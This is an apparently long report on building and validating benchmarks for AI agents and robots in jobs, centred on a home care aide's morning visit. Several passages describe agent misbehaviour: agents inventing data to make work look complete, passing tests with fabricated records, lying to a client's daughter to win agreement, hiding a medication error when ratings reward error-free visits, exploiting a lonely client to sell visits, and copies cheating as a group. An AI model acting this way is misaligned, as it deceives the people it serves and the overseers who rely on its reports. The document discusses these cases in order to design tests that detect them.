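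At least seven of the 12 experts gave the same yes-or-no answer on 9 of the 13 tasks, yes on four and no on five. The OECD calls this a full consensus, but seven of 12 is a low threshold. If 12 people each toss a coin, at least seven get the same side 77% of the time. The experts could also answer "maybe" or "don't know", which makes a majority by chance less likely, but the result is still weak evidence of agreement. One expert's average confidence across the tasks was 30% and another's was 73%.

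The level of detail in the descriptions may have affected the ratings. Experts were 35% confident about a manicure, which had a short description, and 19% confident about chemically waving hair, which had a detailed one. The manicure may be easier, but a short description can also leave out the difficult parts.

Two months later, the OECD changed the method. It added videos and a revised job analysis, dropped four tasks, and had the experts rate AI on specific capabilities that each task requires, as well as the level a human worker would need. The experts liked the videos but found the new scales confusing, and many chose "don't know". The categories overlapped, and the experts were unsure exactly what "human-level" meant and whether to imagine a general-purpose humanoid or a machine built for the task.

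These ratings predate ChatGPT, so they are of little use for judging current agents. Closer agreement among the experts wouldn't have shown that their ratings were right, and the same is true of Frey and Osborne's labels.

### Checking what a score covers

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, focus on the difference between what a task requires and what its grader checks. They grouped O*NET's task statements into 18 work activities that occur across occupations, such as analysis and record-keeping. They recommend that designers report the activity, the test conditions, the required work product, and the part of that product the score covers.

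In one programming task from the APEX-SWE suite, an agent has to upload a file of user records. Six tests check that the program runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the records with the originals, so an agent could upload invented users and pass. Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public tasks of this type in the suite and found that 13 would accept work that altered established data.

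Their record for the room-change task in the morning visit might look like this:

| Field | Room-change task |
|---|---|
| Work activity | Record-keeping |
| Conditions | Photographs from two visits, with no hint that anything has changed |
| Required product | An accurate visit note that a nurse can act on |
| What the score covers | Whether the note reports the dangerous changes and leaves out the harmless ones |

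An agent could report the misplaced walking frame, add that the client ate a good breakfast when it had not seen this, and still get full marks. Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, because the task requires an accurate note but the scoring doesn't check the whole note. The designer should check the note's other statements or claim only that the suite tests hazard detection. The agency may also want the note filed in its records system. If neither the task nor the suite's claims mention filing, the omission limits what the score means but is not a flaw in the test.

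### Watching how people and agents work

Final scores can also hide how an agent got its result. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* recorded 48 freelancers and four agents doing the same 16 computer tasks, saving every click and keystroke along with screenshots. A program split the recordings wherever the screen changed sharply, and a language model merged related pieces into steps, such as "apply formatting to data sheet". The researchers could then match people's steps with the agents'.

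The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including design work that people did by eye. They finished at least 88% faster and cost at least 90% less than people, but their work was worse. Some invented data to make a result look complete. Others couldn't read a file they were given and used a different one from the web. An agent that fills gaps this way might write a convincing visit note about a room it couldn't see properly.

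The recordings also showed that tools can speed up one part of a job but slow down the whole. Freelancers who used AI to help with their usual steps worked 24.3% faster, while those who used it to automate work took 17.7% longer, largely because they had to check and fix the results. A test that times only the agent would leave out this checking and fixing. The agents date from 2025, so the gap in quality has probably narrowed. Recording the work is still a good way to check whether a high score came from doing the task properly.

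### Subtracting what AI can do from what a job requires

Exposure measures estimate how close technology is to a job without testing anything on the job. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* compares an occupation's requirements with AI's ratings on the OECD's nine capability scales. In its simplest form, the gap is

gap = sum of (required level − AI's level) over the scales.

An occupation is more exposed when the gap between its requirements and AI's abilities is smaller. If AI exceeds the requirement on a scale, the gap on that scale should count as 0, because extra language ability, for example, doesn't help a robot lift a client.

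An example from 2025 shows the subtraction. OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* tentatively rated what teachers need in order to adapt their methods and materials to different students. At the time, the OECD placed AI between levels 2 and 3 across its scales, with social interaction at 2:

| Scale | Level the task requires | AI's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
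| Problem solving | 4 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 6 to 8 | 6 to 8 |

An aide's job needs level 5 in both manipulation and robotic intelligence, and AI's original rating was 2 on each, so these two skills alone produce a gap of 6.

Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that the 2026 measure puts the average gap for educational occupations at 5.8 over all nine scales. That is less than the gap for the teacher's single task on three scales, so the early example shouldn't be combined with the new figures. The results also depend heavily on AI's ratings, since the article reports that if AI gained one more level in cognitive capabilities, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing and business jobs.

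### Exposure to robots

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, use a different calculation. They list 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over terrain. A language model rates how closely each one relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. Adding up an ability's 16 ratings gives its relatedness to robotics, R(a). An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average:

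E(o) = Σ R(a) × I(o, a) × L(o, a) / Σ I(o, a) × L(o, a),

where I and L are the ability's importance and level in the occupation, both scaled to a maximum of 1. Suppose a job needs only manual dexterity, with a relatedness of 10 and a weight (I × L) of 0.4, and oral expression, with a relatedness of 4 and a weight of 0.2. Its exposure is (10 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 8. Finally, Sartor and colleagues rescale the results so that the average occupation gets 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

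Healthcare support, which includes home health aides, scores almost exactly 0. The formula doesn't include how well robots perform, so this score doesn't mean that robots can do an average share of an aide's work. If a robot learned to bathe clients, the OECD's gap would shrink but the aide's score would stay the same. Sartor and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound on where physical automation could matter, and say it is suitable only for ranking occupations.

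They also compare it with an older index of exposure to language models, which ranks job families in nearly the opposite order (a correlation of −0.93). Here are all three measures for some job families:

| Job family | OECD gap (lower = more exposed) | Language-model exposure | Robotics exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Production | 2.0 | −0.80 | 0.98 |
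| Sales | 2.6 | 0.62 | −1.00 |
| Legal | 5.8 | 1.39 | −1.43 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 | 0.89 | −1.04 |

The measures differ sharply on legal work, which is among the most exposed on the language-model index and among the least on the OECD's. Workers' judgments place it somewhere in between. In evaluations that Sartor and colleagues cite, experienced workers judged whether models' answers to tasks from their field were good enough to use. They accepted 49.8% of answers to legal tasks, the lowest rate of any job family. But models could save time on so many legal tasks that legal work still ranked tenth of 22 job families in the share of tasks completed acceptably. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the rates are out of date.

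Exposure measures can help researchers decide which jobs to study first, but they can't replace the results of actual work, because agreement with an exposure measure only shows that a suite's scores match another estimate.

### Evidence from real workplaces

In sales, Tannenbaum's website trial links test scores to results, but it compared only two AI agents. A test that ranked agents at random would put two in the right order half the time.

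No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to score several agents or robots on a suite and then compare those scores with their performance on the job in care, customer service or warehouse work. The customer service study with 451 people came fairly close, but its participants were playing customers. RoboDojo used real robots, but at test stations rather than in warehouses. A care agency therefore has no evidence of how much better an agent that scores 80% would look after its clients than one that scores 60%.

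Evidence on whether scores reflect job performance is hard to collect because employers usually deploy only one agent, chosen for its high scores, and never see how the low scorers would have done. Psychologists face the same problem when an employer hires only the best applicants.

### A validation plan for the morning visit

The plan starts with ten raters: six aides, two supervising nurses and two people who receive care at home. Each watches a video of every task, reads its scoring rule and decides whether the task is essential to the job. The results might be:

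| Task | "Essential" | CVR |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the bathing schedule | 7 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Planning an activity | 6 of 10 | 0.2 |
| Noticing what has changed | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| Making breakfast and folding laundry | 9 of 10 | 0.8 |

If ten raters chose by tossing a coin, at least nine would say "essential" 1% of the time, and at least seven would do so 17% of the time. Before dropping the bathing schedule task, the designer should ask the other three raters why they disagreed. If they say that an aide should refer a family quarrel to a supervisor, the designer should keep the task but reward the agent for recognizing when to do so.

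The outcome to predict could be the share of visits that need no correction, either by the aide during the visit or by a nurse in the next two days. The nurse reviews the records and phones the client without knowing which agent was involved or how it scored. The client's opinion is worth recording too, but it shouldn't be the main outcome because, as the OECD's experts pointed out, people tend to accept social shortcomings from a machine that they wouldn't accept from a person.

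No agent should care for a frail client alone during a trial. In real homes, the agent can look at the room through a camera, draft the note, suggest an activity and talk to the family while an aide stays in charge. The agency can test robots in a training apartment, where they make breakfast and fold laundry for healthy volunteers. It should analyze those results separately, because these conditions only approximate the job.

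The trial should assign agents to visits at random and include agents with low scores as well as high ones, provided they pass a safety check. Eight agents with 100 visits each, spread over many clients, would be a reasonable start. With eight agents, a correlation of 0.6 between suite scores and results would have a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.92. With 20 agents, the interval would narrow to 0.21 to 0.82, so the agency should keep adding new agents as they come out.

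The designer should publish in advance which results would count against the suite:

- The four agents with the highest suite scores need corrections at least as often as the other four.
- A cheaper general test, such as GDPval, predicts the visits just as well. Roth and colleagues found that work samples added only 0.06 to what a test of general mental ability predicted about people.
- An agent catches at least 90% of the dangerous changes in the photographs but misses more than a quarter of the hazards that nurses find in clients' homes.

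If one score fails to predict performance on the job, the designer can still use the others. For example, the room-change scores might predict which hazards an agent catches at home, while the scores with the simulated daughter don't predict how it gets on with real families. The designer can then keep the perceptual score and stop reporting the social one until they improve the task.

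## Which skills the lists leave out

The raters in the validation plan judge only the tasks that the designer shows them, so they may not notice what is missing. When the aide takes the clean laundry to the bedroom, for example, she carries the basket in both arms, feels for the edge of the rug with her foot, pushes the door open with her hip and turns sideways to get past the bed. None of O*NET's 17 tasks for home health aides mentions any of this, and few aides would think to bring it up.

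### Skills that nearly everyone has

Researchers use O*NET's ratings mainly to tell occupations apart, and an ability that every job needs to about the same degree doesn't help with that. In Frey and Osborne's weighted sum, for example, a variable with the same rating in all 70 occupations would add the same amount to every score, so the classifier would do equally well without it.

Tests for people also leave out some skills, just as work samples skip whatever all applicants can do. One example, from the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, is finding one's way through a complex environment. Elliott's *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities* adds common sense, learning from a single example and knowledge of one's own past. Designers can borrow tests for some of these skills from research on animals and young children.

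### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that the skills people take for granted were the hardest to give to machines. His *Robots That Rove* (1984) describes the Stanford Cart, a robot that used a television camera to find its way around obstacles. It moved a meter at a time, and its computer worked for about 15 minutes before each move, so crossing a large room took about five hours.

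Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, pointed out that two desk-sized machines at the time could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, while the best robot for finding and moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable. He concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting. He argued that this is because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People fail to appreciate the older skill, he wrote, "because it is shared by every human being and most animals".

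This became known as Moravec's paradox, and it also covers social skills. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks. He expected computers to master the skills at the peaks within another half century.

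### How well the paradox holds in 2026

Finding a way around obstacles, which took the Cart five hours, is now one of the most mature skills in robotics. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that robots already deliver food and carry goods around warehouses, while most tasks that involve handling objects remain in the laboratory. Crossing a room allows a larger margin of error. A robot can be 10 cm off course without any harm, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

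Robots with legs are further behind. For Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026), a reporter asked researchers at two leading companies whether their humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. One answered "Not reliably", and the other didn't think the problem was "totally solved".

Robots' ability to handle objects has improved faster than some experts expected. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, such as opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, while Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* counts 10. A challenge counts as completed once a robot has demonstrated it, even if the robot can't do it reliably.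 Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% after extra training on each task.

Companies have since begun to offer humanoid cleaners for ordinary homes. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes one company that is targeting cluttered, unpredictable rooms. However, experts quoted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years.

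The paradox therefore still roughly holds for skills that use hands and legs, but it may be a poor guide to future progress. The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested it. A proper test would need a fair sample of tasks, but AI researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those tasks out makes it seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. The essay also points out that object recognition was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning largely solved it around 2012.

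Physical Intelligence offers a different explanation from Moravec's. Language models learn from what people write, and nobody writes instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and couldn't put it into words anyway. The company has a commercial interest in this explanation, but it fits one of the company's results, in which a comparison model without earlier training on robot data failed at every challenge. If the explanation is right, people leave such skills out of job descriptions for the same reason, so a suite based on job descriptions will tend to miss the skills that agents had the least chance to learn.

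### Checking three lists

The table shows how well O*NET, Frey and Osborne's nine variables and the OECD's nine scales cover ten skills that an aide or a family member relies on. "Thin" means that a list touches on the skill but doesn't describe it well enough to base a test on.

| Skill or work | O*NET | Nine variables (2013) | OECD scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a cluttered room | Thin: spatial orientation, body coordination | Thin: cramped work space | Present: robotic intelligence |
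| Touch | Absent | Thin: dexterity | Thin: tactile sensors, force |
| Smell and taste | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Strength, balance, stamina | Present: nine physical abilities | Absent | Absent |
| Safe contact with people | Thin: physical closeness, caring for others | Thin: caring for others | Thin: helping a person dress |
| Trust built over months | Thin: maintaining relationships | Absent | Thin: social memory, long-term relationships |
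| Bearing responsibility | Thin: responsibility for others' safety | Absent | Thin: ethical decisions |
| Knowing when to act unasked | Thin: initiative, problem sensitivity | Absent | Thin: when to interrupt a group |
| Learning on the job | Present: active learning | Absent | Present: several scales |
| Unpaid household care | Absent: paid occupations only | Absent | Thin: home assistance |

O*NET's 12 sensory abilities all concern sight, hearing or speech. The government's older job ratings, published with the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, also included feeling and tasting or smelling. Touch matters for laundry as well as for bath water. People feel when fabric slips and adjust their grip almost automatically, which interest.co.nz cites in explaining why laundry is harder for a robot than sprinting.

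Some of the "thin" entries measure the wrong thing. Mouchel and colleagues used O*NET's rating of responsibility for the health and safety of others, which records how much responsibility comes with a job, not how well anyone handles it. An aide knows she can lose her job if she forgets to lock a wheelchair's wheels, but an agent has no job to lose, so somebody at the agency has to answer for its mistakes. A suite can still test part of this skill by checking whether the agent reports its own errors and stops when a task is beyond its ability. The OECD's top level for manipulation includes refusing such tasks.

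Trust is hard to test in one conversation. A designer could simulate 20 visits to the same client, have her ask for small favors during them, and let her mention her near fall in the tub only if the agent has remembered most of those favors. This would test whether the agent behaves in a trustworthy way, but not whether a real client would come to trust it.

Unlike the other rows, unpaid care is a kind of work. The client's daughter uses much the same skills as the paid aide, but she also gets up at night when her mother calls.

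### Are the missing skills just combinations?

A defender of the lists could say that they leave out nothing important, because every skill in the table combines listed ones. Safe contact, for example, might combine dexterity, quick reactions and attention to another person's face. If so, a suite that tests all the parts wouldn't need an extra category.

Having every skill a task requires may not be enough to complete it, however. Elliott notes that an AI system can fail because one of its capabilities is too weak or because it doesn't combine them properly. A tester can find out which by comparing the success rate on the whole task with the rate expected from results on its parts.

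Suppose an agent spots the client's walking frame in 95% of photographs, remembers where it was in 90% of cases and describes it correctly in 98%. If these errors are independent, it should report a misplaced frame in

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 84% of visits.

The agent reports the frame in only 60 of 100 trials, too far below 84 to be chance. The tester then repeats the trials with reminders to compare the room with the last visit and to report anything dangerous. If the success rate rises to about 84%, the agent had all the component skills but didn't use them unprompted. If it stays at 60%, the tests of those skills were probably too easy, or the task needs something that nobody has tested.

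One agent's shortfall isn't enough to justify a new category. The tester should calculate the shortfall for perhaps 20 agents, on this task and on a very different one that also requires acting unasked, such as noticing that the client's speech is slurred. If agents that fall short on one task also tend to fall short on the other, "knowing when to act unasked" deserves its own entry. If the shortfalls are unrelated, and the listed skills predict success on new tasks about as well as a repeat of the same task would, the defender is right.

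Robots can sometimes do a task without a skill that people use for it. Holson had assumed that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass required a sense of force, and that using a key required a hand with many fingers. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reports that he admitted he was wrong after Physical Intelligence did all three with cameras and pincer grippers. Touch could still help, since the robots failed about half the time. A fair test would run the same robot with and without touch sensors on tasks where a camera can't see the point of contact, such as washing the client's back.

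### Harmful skills and skills no worker has

Employers don't ask for deception, so a designer working from job data has no reason to test for it. O*NET lists persuasion, but defines it as getting others to change their minds or behavior, whether or not the change is good for them.

A suite built from such a list can even reward harmful behavior. In the bathing task, an agent could falsely tell the daughter that the nurse had ordered a wash at the basin on most mornings. If she believed it and agreed, the agent would score 245 out of 245 on the points table. The designer needs a separate check for false statements, and an agent that fails it shouldn't get credit for the agreement.

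It also helps to test separately whether an agent can deceive and whether it does so without being told to, because an agent that lies well but never unprompted poses a different risk from one that lies often and badly. Suppose the agent has served the client grapefruit, which her medication rules out, and a nurse asks about breakfast. In the first test, the agent is told to hide the mistake, and the tester counts how often its answers fool readers. In the second, it has no such instructions, but its performance rating depends on error-free visits, and the tester counts how often it hides the mistake anyway.

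The same approach works for manipulation. The agency could tell the agent that extra visits earn the agency more money, and the simulated client could be lonely but need no more help than she already has. The tester would count how often the agent uses her loneliness to sell her more visits. Earlier persuasion tests mostly measured how convincing a model can be, which is weak evidence of whether it would exploit someone. The suite's social average should exclude scores on either kind of test, because higher scores on these tests are worse.

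Agents can also copy skills to one another, which human workers can't do, so no O*NET rating covers it. Moravec noted in 1998 that animals learn individually, whereas one robot's learning can be copied to another. If one agent learns to handle a new type of pill box, thousands of others can have the skill the same day.

Copying an agent also copies its mistakes. Suppose 4,000 aides each visit one client every morning, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the wrong pills. About four clients get the wrong pills on a typical morning, and a day with 20 would be extraordinary. Now suppose 4,000 copies of one agent make no mistakes for 999 mornings, but on the thousandth the clocks change, and every copy misreads the date and gives its client the wrong pills. The average is still four a day, but nurses who could cope with four errors in a morning could not cope with 4,000. Testing one copy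 on an ordinary morning would not reveal this risk.

A suite can test for this by running many copies of the agent at once and changing one condition at a time, such as the date, the language of a label or a software update. It should report the result under the worst condition as well as the average. If the copies can exchange messages, the designer should also test them as a group, because a group may find a solution, or a way to cheat, that a single copy would miss.

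### Jobs can change to avoid a missing skill

A job can be automated even if it now requires a skill that AI lacks, because the employer can change the job so that it no longer requires that skill. Frey and Osborne give the example of a warehouse company that put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots could read their position instead of having to recognize their surroundings.

Employers split skilled work into simpler tasks long before computers. Frey and Osborne cite a nineteenth-century government report in which two craftsmen made a plow in 118 hours of labor, using 11 operations. A factory split the work into 97 tasks among 52 workers and needed 3.75 hours of labor per plow. Each factory worker needed less skill than the craftsmen, and steam power assisted with 72 of the tasks.

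Much of robots' current success also depends on arranging the work to suit them. Rivière and Denain report that warehouse robots pick items with over 99% reliability, partly because companies can design the building around the robots. One of Amazon's robots works in an area that people don't enter, so it doesn't need to handle contact with them safely.

A home care agency could do something similar by replacing the tub with a walk-in shower and a seat, sending the laundry out, and having breakfast delivered. Together, these changes would remove a good part of the aide's morning work without requiring a robot that can fold a damp towel.

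Homes are harder to redesign than warehouses because the cost is spread over fewer visits. If a new bathroom costs $12,000 and saves $15 of labor per visit, it pays for itself after 800 visits. That is over two years of daily baths for one client, but only 80 days in a building where ten people share the bathroom. The client may also refuse to give up her tub. Redesign also leaves out some of what the aide does. A driver delivering meals, for example, won't notice that yesterday's breakfast is still on the table, as an aide might.

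A person working remotely can also supply a skill that a robot lacks. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, reports that a woman in San Francisco tried a humanoid housekeeper for $30 an hour and thought it did a solid job, but a human operator was controlling it from elsewhere.

For these reasons, low scores on a suite are weak evidence that a job is safe from automation. A designer who wants to draw conclusions about employment should run the physical tasks in both an ordinary home and one adapted for the robot, and publish the cost of the changes. If the robot succeeds at bathing a dummy in 10% of trials in the ordinary home and 90% in the adapted one, the future of the job depends more on the cost of adapting bathrooms than on progress in AI.

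### Finding omissions with the critical incident technique

A designer can look for missing skills by collecting stories from work. The psychologist John Flanagan published a method for this, the critical incident technique, in 1954, after he and his colleagues used it to study American military pilots in the Second World War. An incident is critical if something a person did, or failed to do, clearly made the outcome better or worse.

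The interviewer doesn't ask which skills matter, because people tend to answer with the qualities from a job advertisement. For home care, the questions might be:

- Think of a visit in the past month that went much better or much worse because of something the aide did. What led up to it?
- What exactly did the aide do?
- What happened as a result?

The interviewer puts these questions to aides, nurses, clients and relatives, and asks for bad incidents as well as good ones. Two people then separately match each incident to the closest entry in the taxonomy and write down anything that the entry doesn't explain. Here are five invented incidents:

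| Incident | Closest O*NET entry | What it leaves out | Possible task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aide smelled hot plastic and unplugged a heater | Problem sensitivity | Smell | A robot with a chemical sensor works near a warm heater |
| A client slipped, and the aide lowered her to the floor without gripping her bruised arm | Assisting and caring for others | Safe contact | The robot catches a weighted dummy fitted with pressure sensors |
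| A client told her regular aide about a fall that she had hidden from two substitutes | Maintaining relationships | Trust built over months | A simulated client confides only after the agent has kept its promises |
| A client's speech was slurred, but the aide had instructions to report only falls | Problem sensitivity | Acting unasked | The client shows a danger that the instructions don't mention |
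| An aide talked a lonely client into paying for extra visits | Persuasion | Whether the client benefited | The agent earns more if it sells visits she doesn't need |

The designer groups the incidents that no listed skill covers and writes at least one task for each group. Flanagan's rule of thumb was to stop collecting incidents when another 100 add only two or three new kinds of behavior. The number of incidents in a group is a poor guide to its importance, because people remember dramatic events better than ordinary ones, and a gas leak matters even if only one aide has ever smelled one.

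The technique can also miss skills that everyone takes for granted. Aides rarely fail to get a laundry basket past the bed, so few people will report an incident about it. To find such skills, the designer should also collect incidents from trials of robots and other agents. In the agency's training apartment, a tester might see a robot catch its wheel on the rug because the basket blocked its camera, or an agent greet the client as a stranger on the second morning. The tester should write down what happened before anyone explains it as a camera or memory fault, because the explanation may fit an existing category better than the incident does.
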